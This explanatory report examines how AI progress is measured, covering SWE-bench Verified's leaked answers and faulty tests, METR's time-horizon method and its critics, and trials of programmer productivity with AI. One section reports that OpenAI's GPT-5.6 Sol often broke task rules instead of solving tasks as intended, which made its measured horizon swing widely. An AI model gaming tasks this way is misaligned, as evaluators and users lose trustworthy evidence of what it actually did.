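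The assumed curve also determines the spacing between scores. An increase from 150 to 160 does not necessarily represent the same gain in useful ability as an increase from 160 to 170, and a straight line on the index results partly from the formula.

New tests are still needed even when existing ones are combined into an index. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10 and 90 percent, because scores near 0 or 100 percent provide little information about the model's position on the index. If the best models scored near 100 percent on nearly every test, Epoch could no longer place them.

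Faults in the separate tests also affect the index. Ho and colleagues note that many benchmarks are unrealistic or contain errors, and that their collection leans toward mathematics and reasoning. If newer models had all seen a test's answers during training, the index would count their higher scores as greater ability.

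## SWE-bench Verified: leaked answers and faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of how well AI can repair software, and models were exposed to some of its answers. For a year and a half, AI companies routinely quoted scores on it when they released new models. OpenAI, which had helped create the benchmark, stopped doing so in February 2026. OpenAI said that leaked answers made the scores too high and faulty tests made them too low.

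### Bug reports as exam questions

Researchers built the original SWE-bench in 2023 from 2,294 problems that programmers had already fixed in 12 public software projects. A model receives the bug report and the project's code from before the repair, and has to fix the bug. The benchmark then runs two sets of tests that the model can't see. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is gone, and the other checks that nothing else has broken. The model gets credit only if every test passes, although the project's maintainers might still reject a fix that passes.

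Many of these problems were unfair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives the example of a bug report about a setting that had no effect. To pass, a model had to add a warning with the exact wording that the project's programmers had settled on in a discussion the model never saw. OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 problems, with three reviewers for each, and discarded the 68 percent that at least one reviewer considered seriously flawed. They chose 500 of the remainder as SWE-bench Verified, and GPT-4o solved 33.2 percent of them, compared with 16 percent of the original set. The reviewers thought that fewer than one in ten of the 500 would take an experienced engineer more than an hour.

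By February 2026 the best score had risen to 80.9 percent. Better models account for only part of this rise, because scores also depend on the software that lets a model search files and run commands. On an easier subset of SWE-bench, GPT-4 scored from 2.7 to 28.3 percent depending on that software. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which describes the group's own runs of the test, reports that scores rose significantly when the group upgraded its software.

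### OpenAI's audit

Progress had slowed by then, with the record rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's investigation of 138 problems that o3, one of its older models, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 percent). In 35.5 percent of the 138, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. One test called a function by a name that did not appear in the bug report. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for things that were not requested in the report, and the rest of the 82 had assorted faults.

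The 59.4 percent figure covers only the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because a model was having trouble with them. The 82 faulty problems it found are 16 percent of the full 500. That is a minimum, since the audit did not cover the other 362, and it is well above the 5 to 10 percent that Epoch AI had once estimated. Epoch now labels the test "Flawed".

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9 percent, according to *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. One participant there had assumed that scores would level off well below 100. If all 82 problems that OpenAI's reviewers considered faulty were impossible, no model could score above about 84 percent. Mythos Preview failed about 30 problems, so it must have passed at least 50 of the 82. Some of those were perhaps only very difficult, and a good programmer might guess an unstated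 name from a project's conventions. The model may also have remembered some of the answers.

OpenAI had already noticed something similar when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One needed a new option called "edit_only", which the bug report did not specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced that option.

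OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every problem, for up to 15 turns each, to find out what they had memorized. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one problem from a fragment of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code verbatim, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a fix when given only the problem's identification number. Because GPT-5 had access to the answers and might have given hints, OpenAI used another model to check for them, and its researchers reviewed the published examples.

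These examples are convincing evidence that the models trained on some of the answers. But OpenAI did not publish the share of problems each model could recite or an estimate of how much this raised the scores. Its evidence therefore did not fully support its conclusion that gains on the test no longer reflected meaningful gains in real programming.

Anthropic investigated the same possibility for Mythos Preview. According to *SWE-bench*, a summary of the company's report, a Claude model estimated how likely it was that each fix came from memory, ignoring similarities that any competent programmer would produce. Anthropic concluded that contamination did not explain the improvement. This is useful evidence, but Anthropic developed both the model being tested and the model that judged it.

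### How answers reach the training data

Contamination, where test material enters a model's training data, can happen without cheating. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) describes several routes. Text collected from the web may include the test's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that explain the solutions. Test questions can also turn up in the question-and-answer collections that developers use in later training, and some developers may add them on purpose. Developers often remove text that shares long strings of words with a test, but this filter misses paraphrases.

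SWE-bench was especially exposed to answers leaking into training data because its bug reports, fixes and release notes were public, and AI developers want such material to teach models to program. When OpenAI launched the Verified set, it warned that models had probably trained on some of it.

Researchers have several ways to look for contamination, but each sign has an innocent explanation:

| Method | Sign of contamination | Innocent explanation |
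|---|---|---|
| Search the web for the question | Long matching passages | The model never trained on that page |
| Hide part of the question and ask for it | The model supplies the missing words | Anyone could guess them from the context |
| Reword the question | The score falls | The new wording is harder |
| Ask again in separate sessions | The same answer every time | The problem has one obvious solution |
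| Write new questions of the same kind | A lower score on the new ones | The new ones are harder |

*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) proposes the separate sessions. It also cites an earlier finding that, for about a third of successful fixes on the original SWE-bench, the solution appeared in the bug report or its comments. Filtering training data could not prevent that kind of leak.

The methods can give very different estimates. Reddy M and Karmakar tried two of them on 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. A web search flagged 13.8 percent of the questions, while asking models to fill in hidden words and answer options flagged an average of 72.5 percent per model. The second figure is probably much too high, because the researchers compared the models with random guessing, and people can often fill in a missing word in a sentence they have never seen.

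### Old questions against new ones

Comparing results on old and new questions is more informative if the two sets are equally hard. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) made such a comparison for GSM8K, a public set of school arithmetic problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, with similar numbers of steps and similarly large answers. Other people who tried to pick the new problem out of a group of five succeeded 22 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing. People also solved slightly more of the new problems than the old ones in 15 minutes.

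Some models scored up to 8 percent lower on the new problems, but the best models of the time did about equally well on the old and new problems. Even the models with large drops had learned some arithmetic. Microsoft's small Phi-2 model scored 6 percent lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them.

Leaked questions were probably only one cause of the drops. Models that assigned higher probability to the old problems' text tended to have larger drops, but there were clear exceptions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also have trained on very similar problems, or released whichever version of a model did best on the test. Either practice raises a score even if the model never trained on the test questions.

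In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised the existing problems in SWE-bench Verified. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote parts of it without changing what it did. For example, a class called QuerySet might become LedgerSuite. Three models' scores on the full test fell by 6.0 to 11.2 percentage points. A fourth model's score fell by 14.4 points, but they tested it only on the 300 problems with the strongest signs of leakage.

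Most of the drop in scores came from renaming, while rewording the bug reports lowered them by at most 2 points. The models also had to search much more. On one problem, an AI agent took 217 steps instead of 37 to reach the same fix.

Chen and colleagues disguised 110 problems newer than GPT-5.4-mini to check whether the disguise itself made problems harder. The model solved 17.3 percent of them with or without the disguise. This suggests that the disguise did not add difficulty, but 110 problems are too few to be sure. GPT-5.4-mini had lost about a quarter of its score on the old test. Losing the same proportion here would have meant four or five fewer solutions, a difference that chance could easily hide.

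The disguise also removes legitimate knowledge of a project. A programmer who knows a project well can find a bug faster without remembering the fix, and so can a model. The difference in scores still matters to a buyer, because a defense ministry whose code has never been public should probably expect results closer to the scores with the disguise.

### What leaks do to a trend

Suppose a model scores 80 percent on a test, that 30 percent of the questions were in its training data, and that it got 95 percent of those right. If *u* is its score on the questions it had not seen, then

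0.80 = 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × *u*

so *u* is 0.515/0.70, or about 74 percent. If the leaked questions were no easier than the others, the leak added about 6 points.

For a claim about progress, the size of the boost matters less than whether it changes. These are three ways in which a later model could reach the same 80 percent:

| Leak | Score on unseen questions | Reported score | Real gain | Reported gain |
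|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 6 points to both models | 44 to 74 | 50 to 80 | 30 | 30 |
| Adds 6 points to the later model only | 50 to 74 | 50 to 80 | 24 | 30 |
| Gives both models 95% on the same 30% of questions | 40 to 74 | 56.5 to 80 | 34 | 23.5 |

Leaked answers that raise every model's score equally don't change the trend. They exaggerate progress only if the boost grows over time. If the boost shrinks, they hide some of the progress. This happens when a weaker and a stronger model have both seen the same leaked questions, because the weaker model would have failed more of them without help and so gains more.

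The boost from leaked answers on SWE-bench Verified may well have grown, since people kept copying and discussing the problems after 2023 and later models could train on that material. It is very unlikely to explain most of the rise in scores, which was almost 48 points between GPT-4o and the record of February 2026. If leaks had added nothing to the first score and 11 points to the last, about the largest drop Chen and colleagues found on the full test, some 37 points would remain. This is only a rough check, because they did not test the record holder. But in the last six months of that period, the record rose by just 6 points, and a growing boost from leaks could account for all of it.

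### Replacements and secret tests

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post published the next day, reported an audit of 100 of the benchmark's problems, done with Claude's help. Many tests barely checked the feature that the model had to add. In one case, the test copied a mistake from the project's original code, so a correct solution would fail.

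OpenAI reached a similar view more than four months later. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026) dates this to July 8. Scores had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. Some faults lowered that last figure, while lenient tests raised it by letting incomplete fixes pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that OpenAI did not name another replacement.

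Developers can also drop the suspect problems. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that Anthropic did so for the main published scores of Claude Opus 4.7. Testers can instead keep adding problems newer than the models, as the benchmark SWE-rebench does. This prevents most leaks, but each batch is small and may differ in difficulty, which makes long trends harder to follow. For instance, GPT-5.4-mini's score of 17 percent on the newer problems can't be compared directly with its 47 percent on SWE-bench Verified.

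*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) avoided leaks by using programming languages that almost nobody uses. The best models solved all 80 of its problems in Python, but at most 11 percent in any of the five obscure languages. But much of that gap has nothing to do with leaked answers, because the inventors of these languages made them difficult on purpose. Programs in one of them, for example, are written using only spaces, tabs and line breaks.

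The most direct remedy is to keep the questions secret, as Epoch does with FrontierMath, but then outsiders cannot look for errors. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues point out in *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) that whoever runs a private test controls who can take it, what it contains and how it is scored. By contrast, anyone could inspect SWE-bench Pro, and an outsider did within a day of OpenAI's recommendation. Secrecy is also incomplete, because testers usually have to send their questions to a company's computers to test its private models.

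Wohnig and colleagues propose a compromise in which testers keep questions secret until they use them, then retire and publish some after each round. Zhang and colleagues had done something similar with GSM1k, promising to release every problem by June 2025. Outsiders can then find mistakes in the published questions, though only after people have relied on the scores.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) suggests combining many tests so that their separate faults average out. Contamination would still distort the result, as it would the Epoch Capabilities Index.

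### Missing error margins

SWE-bench Verified received far more scrutiny than most benchmarks do. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 articles from leading AI conferences that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. Only 16 percent of the articles used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Evidence of construct validity, meaning that the benchmark measured the ability it was supposed to, appeared in 53 percent. The review excluded benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so the figures may not hold for the benchmarks that developers quote most often.

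On SWE-bench Verified, the standard error of a score near 80 percent is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8 percent was therefore statistically indistinguishable from the record of 80.9, and a 2-point lead would have been little more informative.

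## METR's time horizon: task length as a measure of ability

An outsider can learn little about what work a model can do from a score of 80.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified, and a test scored in percent eventually saturates. METR, which evaluates AI models, tries to avoid both problems by measuring ability in hours of human work. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, at which the model should succeed at a stated rate, usually 50 percent. When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the leading models had a 50 percent horizon of about 50 minutes, and the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

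Much of the public argument that AI is improving exponentially now relies on METR's chart of these horizons. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note that the New York Times compared the chart to Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. They add that the chart helped build support for slowing AI development, including from Senator Bernie Sanders.

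### How METR gets the number

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a set of tasks drawn mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as looking up a fact, take a person seconds or minutes, and the longest take up to 30 hours. Each task has clear instructions, and a computer can score the result.

METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the models get, and asks them to work as fast as they can. About four people typically attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, which limits the influence of one very slow person. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half.

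Next, METR runs each model on each task, usually six times, and fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α − β × log₂(*t*)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success and *t* is the time the task takes a human. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, which are 4 to 1 when the chance of success is 80 percent. A higher α means a more capable model, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of task length divides the odds by the same factor.

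At a 50 percent chance of success, the odds are 1 to 1 and the left side is zero, so the 50 percent horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80 percent, the odds are 4 to 1 and the left side is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39, so the 80 percent horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β).

METR fits these curves without using the models' release dates, and adds the dates only when it plots each model's horizon against the day it came out. The exponential trend therefore comes from the results rather than from the formula used to fit the curves.

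### Reading a 12-hour horizon

Consider a model with a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours and an 80 percent horizon of 1.5 hours, which is close to METR's figures for the best models in early 2026. Three doublings separate 1.5 hours from 12, and over that range the odds fall from 4 to 1 to even. Each doubling therefore divides the odds by the cube root of 4, or about 1.59. A 48-hour task is two doublings longer than a 12-hour one, so the odds fall to about 0.4 to 1, a 28 percent chance. The same arithmetic gives the rest of the curve:

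| Time the task takes a person | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 48 hours | 28% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 1.5 hours | 80% |
| 27 minutes | 90% |
| 9 minutes | 95% |
| 44 seconds | 99% |

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 12 hours. The figure measures how hard the tasks are, though many people take it to mean that a model can work alone for 12 hours. A model that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person, partly because it often writes a program in one go and has less to look up. Repeating a task doesn't make it longer, so METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

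METR's contractors had never worked on the projects involved, so their times resemble those of a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who knew the project would often be faster, so METR thinks its human times are probably too long, which would make the time horizons too long as well.

A model succeeds about half the time on tasks as long as its time horizon, but it tends to get the same result each time it attempts a particular task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83 percent of cases, a model's attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed, whereas independent attempts would have agreed only about 60 percent of the time. An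 organization can therefore learn which jobs a model does dependably by testing it on its own work. But if the model fails at a job, trying again often won't help.

### Why there is no 99 percent figure

METR's data cannot support the calculation in the last row of the table. METR declines to publish a 99 percent horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and because a few faulty tasks could change the result.

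To be 95 percent confident that a failure rate is below 1 percent, a tester needs about 300 independent successes without a failure, since 0.99 to the power 299 is about 0.05. METR's suite had only 228 tasks, of all lengths. If one task in a hundred were impossible because of a scoring mistake, even a perfect model could score at most 99 percent. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found faults in at least 16 percent of the problems.

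The result also depends on the shape of the curve. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical puzzles and compares METR's curve with one on which the chance of success decays exponentially with human time. The two curves ranked the models in much the same order and gave broadly similar horizons, but they differ greatly at the ends. When both pass through 50 percent at 12 hours, the exponential curve puts the 99 percent point at about 10 minutes, while METR's puts it at 44 seconds. For a 48-hour task, the exponential curve gives a 6 percent chance of success, compared with 28 percent on METR's.

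Even the 80 percent horizon is less reliable than it seems. METR (2026) explains in a note on its method's limits that two parameters are too few to fit the top and bottom of the curve separately. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the fitted curve flattens, and the 80 percent horizon can fall even though the model is no worse at short tasks. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argues that the 80 percent horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

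METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate, because the 50 and 80 percent trends are very similar. That is plausible, but the growth rate doesn't show how long those horizons are. A programmer who can test the code and try again may accept a model that fails one time in five. Someone choosing targets or operating an air defense system usually cannot try again, and needs to know how long a task can be before the model fails one time in a hundred or a thousand, a figure METR does not have.

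### From seven months to 3.6

METR's estimates of the doubling time have become shorter. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year:

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year | A one-hour horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025, models since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3 times | 11 hours |
| Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2023 | about 129 days | 7.1 times | about 50 hours |
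| November 2026, with longer tasks | 3.6 months | 10 times | about 100 hours |

The middle row comes from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228. The last row comes from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), a news report on METR's latest results.

The rows exaggerate how abruptly progress sped up because they cover different periods and tasks. A line that starts in 2019 averages in several slower years. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in the first part of 2025, which looks more like a gradual acceleration. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the enlarged suite, predicted that the pace would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending. METR's November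 results show no slowdown yet.

The original trend underestimated later progress, which weakens the skeptics' case. A seven-month doubling time, starting from 50 minutes in early 2025, predicts about 2.7 hours a year later. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so even the lower end was almost twice the prediction.

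METR had already noted in its first report that progress might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, though it had only six data points. A four-month doubling time would have given a time horizon of 6.7 hours, which is inside the interval. Anyone who forecasts AGI from this trend has to choose between such rates, and that choice affects the forecast far more than the starting point does.

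### Too few long tasks

The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because METR was running out of tasks hard enough for it. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. The enlarged suite had 31 tasks of at least eight hours, up from 14. Cotra, who works at METR, counts 19 software tasks that should take a person more than eight hours, and reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

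A tester needs many tasks both shorter and longer than the length at which a model succeeds 50 percent of the time to estimate that length well. If a model solves most of the longest tasks, the 50 percent point lies near or beyond the end of the data, and the estimate depends on a few results. In May 2026, when METR published its estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, it added a notice to its chart warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A time horizon has no upper limit in principle, but the length of the longest tasks limits what the test can measure, much as the maximum score of 100 percent does on FrontierMath.

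Small choices in the analysis also matter more near this limit. METR found a mistake in its use of regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from following the data too closely. Correcting the mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent and affected older models less, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

The human times are also less reliable for long tasks. METR had no usable human timings for 29 percent of the 228 tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead. Cotra writes that this happened more often with long tasks, which now determine the leading models' scores. Paying several engineers to spend days on the same problem is expensive, and some of them will fail to solve it.

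### One model with three horizons

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exposed a different problem. During its tests the model often broke the rules of a task instead of solving it as intended, and METR detected this more often than with any other public model it had run on its standard software. The horizon depends almost entirely on how one scores those attempts:

| Scoring of rule-breaking attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
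|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Excluding the attempts removed all data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

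Counting rule-breaking as failure makes sense for an employer, who did not get the work they asked for. But the lower score then reflects the model's conduct as well as its ability. Someone worried about what the model could do might want to know whether it could have solved the same tasks honestly, which none of the three methods measures. METR adds that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model breaks the rules, so a different tester might get a different horizon for the same model.

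METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing systems, based partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This was a sensible judgment, but because METR used the trend to interpret the new result, that result cannot be an independent test of the trend.

OpenAI also had the right to review METR's report before publication because the report drew on confidential information. METR says it did not change its conclusions and warns readers against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

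### A week's work and the judgment tasks

On November 20, 2026, Kinniment and colleagues at METR published results from a new set of tasks, many far longer than the old ones. Faisal reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or roughly 40 hours. That is almost 50 times the horizon of March 2025.

METR added longer tasks to address the 16-hour limit, but the timings are less reliable because most of the human times in the new set are estimates. If an expert guesses 40 hours for a task that would take 20, the task appears twice as long as it is, and no one can detect the error unless someone does the task.

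METR also added open-ended tasks that a computer cannot score, because much of AI research consists of decisions such as which question to pursue. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, but METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

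Models are improving at such work. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5's evaluation designs "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier it had rated models "clearly below the bar". But the scale is rough and there are only a few such tasks, so METR cannot yet derive a doubling time for judgment. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects such trends to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, who has long argued that AI's effects will arrive gradually, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised that the models fell short.

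The difference probably arises because developers have trained models most intensively on the kind of work that METR can most easily measure. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check many attempts quickly, as it can with programs and mathematical proofs. METR's original suite consists of the same kind of task, because automatic scoring also needs clear criteria.

### Errors in the level and errors in the slope

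METR publishes its analysis code and the results of its runs, so critics have recalculated the chart. Outsiders cannot repeat the whole experiment because some of the tasks are private.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post of November 29, examined the data on how long humans take to complete the tasks. METR treats these times as exact and ignores the people who failed. Accounting for the failures raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

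We would expect this from an error that affects all tasks equally. If every human time is 2.3 times too long, a rise from 10 to 100 hours is really a rise from 4.3 to 43, which is still tenfold. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the error would change the date when models reach a given horizon by only about four months.

An error that grows with task length would be more serious. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had assigned stronger engineers to the harder tasks, and asked METR for the data needed to check. If METR had done so, its estimates for long tasks would be shorter than the time a typical professional needs, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

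Nathan Witkin objects to METR's tasks in *Against the METR Graph*, published in the AI publication Transformer. METR's defenders had replied to such criticism by pointing to other fields, where METR found similar exponential growth but different absolute horizons. Witkin answers that the similar growth does not confirm METR's result, because the other tests have the same faults: guessed human completion times, unrealistic tasks, and AI companies that train their models hard for all of them.

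This is a good objection to the defense from other fields, and recalculating METR's data cannot answer it. If companies have trained harder for such tests each year, the measured slope would be too steep, just as a growing leak of answers would exaggerate progress on SWE-bench Verified. But models have done large jobs outside any test. Cotra mentions agents that wrote a web browser or a compiler, or converted a large game to run on another system, work that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than the agents' measured horizons would have suggested. These were still well-specified software jobs, so they support METR's result for that kind of work but are weak evidence about other kinds.

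Commenters on *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 LessWrong post, also disputed whether METR's curve creates the trend. One cited the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5, from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours, and said there was too little data for reliable conclusions. Another replied that many other curves fit the results reasonably well and still produce exponential growth. Both can be right, since a trend across many models can be clear even when the estimate for each model is imprecise.

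Moss fitted four growth models to METR's data. They fit the past data about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely. A straight line on METR's chart is a reasonable summary of progress so far, but the data do not favor it over curves that bend upward or downward later.

### Whether an hour is always the same size

Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, argues that benchmark scores in general share a weakness of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which equal steps need not mean equal gains in ability. Measuring tasks by the time they take people provides a familiar unit, the hour, but avoids this problem only if tasks become harder for AI at a steady rate as they become longer for people.

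Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption. They replaced the log₂(*t*) in METR's formula with a flexible curve fitted to the data. The curve was nearly straight over most of its length but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. For AI, a task that takes a person half an hour was hardly more difficult than one that takes a few minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

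To check that the new curve was not fitting noise, they repeatedly hid a fifth of the task families and predicted the results on them. Their method was more accurate than the standard one on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of those horizons moved outside METR's published margins. For the strongest models, the two methods gave nearly the same results.

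So the criticism has little effect on recent estimates, and the two statisticians say they do not dispute the exponential growth. They also calculated each model's general ability on the suite without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's horizons almost perfectly. METR's chart may therefore measure ability at these software tasks more accurately than it measures time horizons in minutes.

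Their warning about longer tasks matters more for the November results. Nobody has shown that difficulty keeps rising steadily for tasks longer than 30 hours. If it flattens again between a day and a week of work, a small improvement could move a model's horizon from one to the other. If it steepens, the horizon could stall while models keep improving.

In some other fields too, the time a task takes people is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. METR found that it did little to predict which questions about videos AI could answer. Nguyen and Fithian cite an April 2026 study that found only a weak relationship between human time and AI success across a broad range of workplace tasks. METR expects horizons for economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. An intelligence agency therefore cannot infer from a 40-hour horizon in software that a model can write a report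 that would take an analyst a week.

### Minutes instead of hours

Two AI companies have now published figures on how their models perform on their own employees' work. In the week of METR's update, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on the real tasks its staff assign them than on the easier tasks in METR's original suite. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, combined OpenAI's data with Google's figures for Gemini 4 Argon. At an 80 percent success rate, the horizon on real work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and about 9 minutes at Google. Naam estimated that the same models' horizons on METR's suite would be 33 times higher for OpenAI and 41 times higher for Google.

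Those ratios are less certain than they look. METR had not measured the models, so Naam, an author and investor, inferred their horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index. Some of the employees' requests may also have been impossible, which would lower the success rate for reasons unrelated to the model. Still, METR's own findings are consistent with Naam's. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the whole piece of work instead of relying on automatic tests.

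If the gap between tests and real work were constant, the doubling time would be the same for both, and models would reach each level in practice some time after reaching it on the test. At 3.6 months per doubling, a 33-fold gap is a delay of about 18 months. But Naam finds that the gap roughly tripled between June and October because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. Four months of data from one company is too little to establish a trend. If the gap keeps widening, METR's doubling time overstates how quickly AI is improving at the work people give it.

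## Programmers at work: test scores against results in use

Naam had to infer how OpenAI's and Google's models would have done on METR's tasks. Timing people as they do their jobs with and without AI shows more directly whether it helps them. METR has done this with programmers, whose work most resembles the tests.

### The 2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 programmers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. On average, the programmers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had about 1.1 million lines of code.

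Each programmer listed real jobs, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each job. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, among the best models of early 2025. The programmers finished 246 jobs of about two hours each, reported their times and recorded their screens.

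The programmers defined the jobs before the coin flip, which matters because earlier studies often counted lines of code or the number of changes. AI can raise both without getting more work done, for instance by writing longer code. Other studies used artificial exercises. In one, programmers with AI took 56 percent less time to write a very simple web server, but AI has probably trained on many such programs.

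Jobs took 19 percent longer when the programmers were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. Outside experts had forecast even larger savings, with economists predicting 39 percent and machine learning researchers 38 percent.

The recordings show that with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. They also knew their projects so well that they had little to gain from help, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge that they took for granted. Becker and colleagues consider these explanations tentative, because 246 jobs are too few to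 compare subgroups reliably.

The programmers were fairly good at predicting which jobs would take longest, but wrong about whether AI would help. Some said working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster. A defense ministry that surveyed these 16 people about their new software would have concluded that it saved a fifth of their time.

The result applies to experienced programmers working on familiar code with the tools of early 2025. Becker and colleagues wrote that more reliable AI could speed up the same programmers on the same projects, and METR soon had some evidence of such a speedup.

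### Programmers who avoid working without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first, and more than 800 jobs. METR (2026) published the estimates in February. Set beside the earlier figures, they look like this:

| Estimate | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers' own belief after the first trial | −20% | none given |
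| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new intervals include zero, so the second trial alone does not establish that AI saved time. METR still thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, partly because of what participants told its staff. It also thinks the new estimates are probably too low.

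Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some declined to join the trial. Of those who joined, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some jobs rather than risk having to do them by hand. One described avoiding jobs that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

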